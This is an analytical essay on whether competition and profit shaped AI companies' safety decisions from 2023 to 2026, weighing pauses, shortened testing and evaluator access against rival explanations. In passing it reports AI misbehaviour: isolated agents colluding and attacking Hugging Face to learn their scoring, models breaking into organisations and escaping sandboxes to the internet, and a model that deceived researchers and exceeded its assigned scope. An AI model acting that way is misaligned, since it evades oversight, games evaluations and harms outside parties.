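The number of companies matters because luck averages out only in a large group. Suppose a hasty company has a 90% chance of surviving each year and a careful one has an 80% chance. If 1,000 of each start out, about 590 hasty and 328 careful ones will remain after five years, so an observer can confidently predict that most survivors will be hasty. If only one hasty company and two careful ones start out, there is a 22% chance that after five years the hasty one will have failed and at least one careful one will remain. With a handful of frontier companies, the prediction could easily be wrong even if haste does help companies survive.

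The richest AI companies also rarely fail. Anthropic has large cash reserves, and Google and Meta can pay for AI with profits from advertising. In Alchian's account, a company survives if it makes any profit, even if it could have made more. A company with plenty of money can therefore keep an expensive safety team for years or keep making expensive mistakes.

Selection can still work through growth, without any company going bankrupt. Suppose hasty companies start with 10% of the market and triple their sales every year, while careful ones double theirs. The hasty companies will have most of the market in the sixth year. If their sales multiply by only 2.2 each year, it will take about 23 years. AI revenue has grown fast enough for market shares to change quickly, but nobody has measured how much of that growth comes from haste. Alchian thought copying was also an important part of selection.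 Companies copy rivals that seem to be doing well, though they may copy habits that had nothing to do with the success.

A company learns within weeks whether customers like a new model, but it may be careless for a decade without causing a disaster. Selection will therefore favour speed and everyday reliability long before it penalises carelessness about rare disasters. If a disaster is large enough to destroy the careful companies too, selection can't penalise that carelessness at all.

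Alchian's conditions fit a company's models much better than they fit the companies themselves. Developers can make dozens of versions of a model, collect people's votes on them within days and discard all but the most popular, as Meta did with the 27 versions it tested before releasing Llama 4. If people prefer answers that flatter them, this process can produce a flattering model even if nobody at the company intended to.

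## What AI companies did from 2023 to 2026, compared with what incentives predicted

A fair test of the incentive claim needs a prediction, written down beforehand, that names the company, the behaviour and a date. It also needs a rival explanation that predicts something else, because behaviour that both explanations predict isn't evidence for one over the other. For example, a critic might have written in June 2026 that OpenAI would not cancel the release of any flagship model before the end of the year, however badly the model did in safety tests. Someone who believed that OpenAI's managers took the danger seriously could have bet against this, and would have won when OpenAI cancelled a flagship release in September.

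### What people predicted in writing

Published predictions are much less specific than this. Harris argued in 2024 that companies would rush out risky products, but gave no date or measure of haste. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by employees, described each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. At the end of that month, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gave some figures for that pressure, reporting that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI and that a record third of American wealth depended on the same shares.

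More claims followed in September, after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argued that commercial rivals rarely hold back, citing Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on 15 September that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other wouldn't take advantage. A week later, two days after OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, Mills reported critics' view that the financial incentives to push ahead would always outweigh safety.

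These claims were proved wrong almost immediately if they were forecasts that no company would slow down alone. They may all be true if they only described the pressure on companies, but then a pause couldn't have refuted them.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, came closer to making a testable forecast. He endorsed Amodei's call to slow down but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. His forecast about research proved wrong about a week later, when OpenAI stopped training, though only for 11 days. OpenAI also withheld a model before the end of the month, as he had said companies could.

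### Shorter tests and weaker promises

The best evidence that competition influenced AI companies is that OpenAI spent less time on safety testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangers. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and one told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI limited safety tests of GPT-4o to about a week, and that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release.

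OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o, and in 2025 it said that automation had made its tests more efficient. If automation explains the shorter tests, they should find as many dangers as before, and testers should have few complaints. But if OpenAI rushed the tests, testers should run out of time and users should find faults that the tests missed. The complaints in both newspapers suggest haste. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users, but this is weaker evidence of haste because OpenAI had no test for flattery and more time might not have helped.

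OpenAI also revised its safety framework that month, adding that it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The reasoning seems to be that OpenAI's caution prevents less harm once a similar system is available. But rivals can also see from the clause that their carelessness could lower OpenAI's standards. Because OpenAI has to announce any adjustment, outsiders can check whether this happens.

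The same framework has a much more demanding rule for models that reach its "Critical" threshold, such as those that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that the rule calls for halting further development of such a model until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September 2026 and began releasing it two days later. In late October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also met the threshold, and said Terra kept the protections built for Astra. The rule may have led OpenAI to build better safeguards, but it didn't keep Critical models off the market for long.

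In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge it had held since 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone.

Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict this change, since a company in the race it describes takes less care when its lead is small. Anthropic gave competition as its reason. But a company that cared only about public safety could give the same reason, if it believed that stopping alone would give the lead to a more careless developer. So although the change is good evidence that competition influenced Anthropic's policy, it does little to show that greed did.

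A forecaster who relied on the new policy would also have misjudged what Anthropic did next. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical techtrenches.dev blog post about Anthropic, Amodei later wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The delay began in the same month that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

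### The attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR investigated and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

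Anthropic had a similar problem. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies then held back some of their work.

| What the company did | Trigger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training aimed at new releases (August) | The attack on Hugging Face | The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI started its largest planned run on 28 August |
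| Anthropic halted external hacking tests and paused riskier training (August) | The three break-ins | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI stopped training its most capable models (20 September) | A research model reached the internet | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (late September) | Poor results in internal tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
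| Anthropic delayed training its next model (announced in autumn) | No incident, according to Anthropic | Anthropic plans to start in January 2027 |

These were real delays, but most were short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after it started its largest training run. The delays contradict the strong version of the incentive claim but are consistent with the weak version.

The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and some succeeded. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI patched the weaknesses it found and tightened its network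 restrictions. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while evading its monitors.

NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's escape to 2 September. This is probably a mistake, since an 11-day pause ending on 1 October must have begun on 20 September. NDTV also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. They announced this on 22 October, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities before it resumed training.

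OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. A competitor willing to pause only while OpenAI did would therefore have relied on outdated news for twice as long as the pause lasted. Fudenberg and Koh's model shows why such delays make mutual restraint harder.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to explain commercially. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Businesses that give an agent access to their accounts would care about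 these faults, so a company that wanted only to please its customers might have made the same decision.

OpenAI's sacrifice was also limited. It released other models in the meantime, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI claims that Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

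### Amodei's essay and the embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and make AI's risks worse. He had previously put his hopes in a race to the top, but he now thought companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI had begun to advance much faster over the summer, and another was the attack on Hugging Face.

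He proposed that Anthropic give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments eventually seek agreement with authoritarian states. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They gave up little by doing so, however, because none of them had to slow down unless the others did. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later.

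The first step was different because Anthropic could take it alone. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic said it wanted to be accountable to the public but couldn't publish everything, since some information could help attackers or competitors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal tools. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can redact some information, such as customer data and details of how its models work.

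According to techtrenches.dev, METR reported on 5 November that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably caused about 80% of the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had begun its review on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, so the pledge partly extended work already under way.

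thezvi thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI, which made the same promise, have done something useful but have given evaluators less than full employee-like access. He attributes this to cost, inconvenience and the need to protect intellectual property. These are commercial pressures, and they seem to have affected how much evaluators could see more than whether the companies let them in. A forecaster who predicted only "they will keep the promise" or "they will break it" would have missed this.

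### A delay without an incident

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off training its next model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had decided that its next models required better alignment and better protection against theft of their weights than it had at the time, so it moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

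If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would equal about half its lead. The delay looks smaller relative to the danger, since it would lengthen Gan's 18-month race by only about 8%.

Amodei also introduced a rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees this as a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

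The blogger at techtrenches.dev wrote in June that Anthropic would never have to keep an earlier promise to slow down if every rival did the same, because at least one rival never would. That promise is still untested, but Anthropic then slowed down without its rivals, which the blogger's view of the company gave little reason to expect.

The blogger's main objection now is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or can tell when training starts. But Anthropic also disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October, and a false statement there could lead to legal trouble. The blogger therefore accepts that Anthropic delayed something.

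### Conviction, fear or money

People have explained this restraint in at least three ways, which lead to different predictions. Executives may have become convinced that the danger was growing. They may have feared lawsuits and losing the trust of customers and officials. Or they may have been short of money and presented a necessary slowdown as caution.

| | Conviction | Fear of liability and lost trust | Financial strain |
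|---|---|---|---|
| When restraint begins | When the danger grows, even without an incident | After an incident that outsiders know or will learn about | When money runs short |
| When it ends | When the danger has fallen | When customers and officials feel reassured | When new money arrives |
| Spending on chips | Shifts towards safety or falls | Barely changes | Falls |

Fear explains OpenAI's pauses well. Both followed incidents, and both ended within about two weeks. ANI reports that OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Any of those organisations might sue or warn others. OpenAI noticed the September escape itself, but if it had ignored that warning and outsiders had later found out, another incident like the Hugging Face one would have been much more damaging. Conviction could also explain the pauses, because the incidents gave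 executives new evidence of danger.

Conviction is a more plausible explanation for Anthropic's delays. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months and says that no incident caused the later delay in pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If he believes this, he should be willing to make sacrifices for better choices.

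But Anthropic hasn't always acted as a company driven by conviction would. According to techtrenches.dev, Politico reported in October that Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill that would have overridden some state safety rules. The draft let the government ask a court to halt a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Two days later, a policy lead at Anthropic said the company would change the language on state laws. In November, Amodei argued that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. He may have changed his mind, or the company may have wanted different things from Congress and from the public.

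How someone acting on conviction would behave also depends on what they believe. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small, so a six-week delay might seem adequate to him. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risks that small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. If Lifland ran Anthropic and stopped for only six weeks, that would be strong evidence that he wasn't acting on conviction.

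The evidence for financial strain is weaker. Financial Express (2026) reports that the five largest cloud companies together issued about $35 billion of debt a year from 2020 to 2024, $93 billion in 2025, and about $170 billion in 2026 by the time of the September statements. It calls the timing suspicious but says it would be premature to conclude that money explains the calls for caution. Most of the debt also belonged to companies other than the two that paused. Anthropic's revenue was rising quickly, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the company had been profitable for two quarters in a row.

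Neither OpenAI's 11-day pause nor Anthropic's delay looks like a way to cut costs. A short pause wouldn't save much money, because AI companies commit to large purchases of computing power in advance and pay for many of their chips whether or not they are training a model. A company short of money would do better to cancel orders or rent its chips to someone else.

OpenAI's decision to postpone its stock market listing is harder to interpret. Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay it, and Bloomberg later reported that OpenAI had pushed it back to 2027 while it raised private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A company that badly needed cash would have a reason to list quickly, but it would also have a reason to wait if its accounts were disappointing, because listing would require it to publish them. When OpenAI files a prospectus, its finances for late 2026 should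 help show whether safety concerns or disappointing accounts better explain the delay.

Another financial explanation is that talk of danger helps sell shares because it makes the technology sound powerful. Alberto mentions this as one reading of Amodei's September essay in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, though he takes Amodei's worries at face value. The blogger at techtrenches.dev points out that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 all came close to a product launch or a financing event. Amodei's September essay came 10 days before a new model, and his November essay came 11 days after the company's listing.

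This coincidence is less impressive than it sounds, because Anthropic had so many launches and financial events. The blogger's account includes model releases on 22 September and 9 November, the prospectus on 26 October and the listing on 19 November. Of the 91 days from September to November, 70 were within 11 days of at least one of these events. If two essays were published on random days in that period, both would fall that close to an event about 59% of the time.

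Share prices don't settle whether this was marketing either. AI stocks fell after the September calls for a slowdown, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and a marketing campaign should have avoided that. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the November announcement, but techtrenches.dev acknowledges that index funds had to buy the stock that day, which could also explain the rise.

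Karpf suggests a subtler commercial motive. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead when it asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that applies to everyone protects the leader's position. That motive could explain Anthropic's support for common rules, but not why Anthropic would delay its own model while its competitors continued, or why OpenAI, which was behind in Karpf's account, agreed.

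### Explaining a pause after it has happened

As with any delayed release, someone who thinks companies care only about money can say afterwards that OpenAI paused to protect its reputation.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that before the attack on Hugging Face, someone thought there was a 40% chance that OpenAI would pause training that autumn if conviction guided it, and a 10% chance if self-interest did. A pause would then favour conviction by

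40% / 10% = 4 to 1.

If this person first thought the two motives were equally likely, the pause should make them 80% confident that the motive was conviction, up from 50%.

But the attack gave customers and officials a reason to punish a company that carried on as before, so even a self-interested company became more likely to pause. If the probability of a pause rose to 35% for a self-interested company and stayed at 40% for one acting from conviction, a pause would favour conviction by only about 1.1 to 1, and confidence in that explanation should rise from 50% to just 53%. Two such pauses, even if counted as separate evidence, would favour conviction by only about 1.3 to 1.

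It is reasonable to raise the probability of a pause under self-interest after learning about the attack, but not after learning about the pause. With the original figures, the absence of a pause would have favoured self-interest by 90 to 60, or 1.5 to 1, compared with only 65 to 60 with the new figures. Someone who says afterwards that self-interest made a pause fairly likely must therefore also accept that a decision to keep training would have been very weak evidence of self-interest.

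The same rule applies to people who credit executives with good motives. They can attribute a long pause to deep concern and a short one to the company solving the problem quickly. If a pause of any length would have fit their view, its length isn't evidence for it.

Anthropic's delay in pretraining could be a better test than OpenAI's pauses, since Anthropic says no incident caused it. But one might still have predicted some delay from self-interest, because Anthropic would have looked insincere if it had asked everyone to slow down and changed nothing itself. Before Anthropic disclosed the delay, nobody seems to have published an estimate of how likely one was.

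People who disagree about what drives Anthropic can still test their views against its next decision. Amodei says that Anthropic will postpone pretraining again if necessary. If OpenAI releases a clearly better model in December, before Anthropic has met its own security standard, someone who thinks conviction guides Anthropic should expect it to wait, while someone who thinks competition does should expect it to start in January anyway. METR's staff might be able to determine whether Anthropic had met the standard, though redactions could prevent them from publishing the answer. Both sides would need to write down their predictions, with probabilities, before the end of December.
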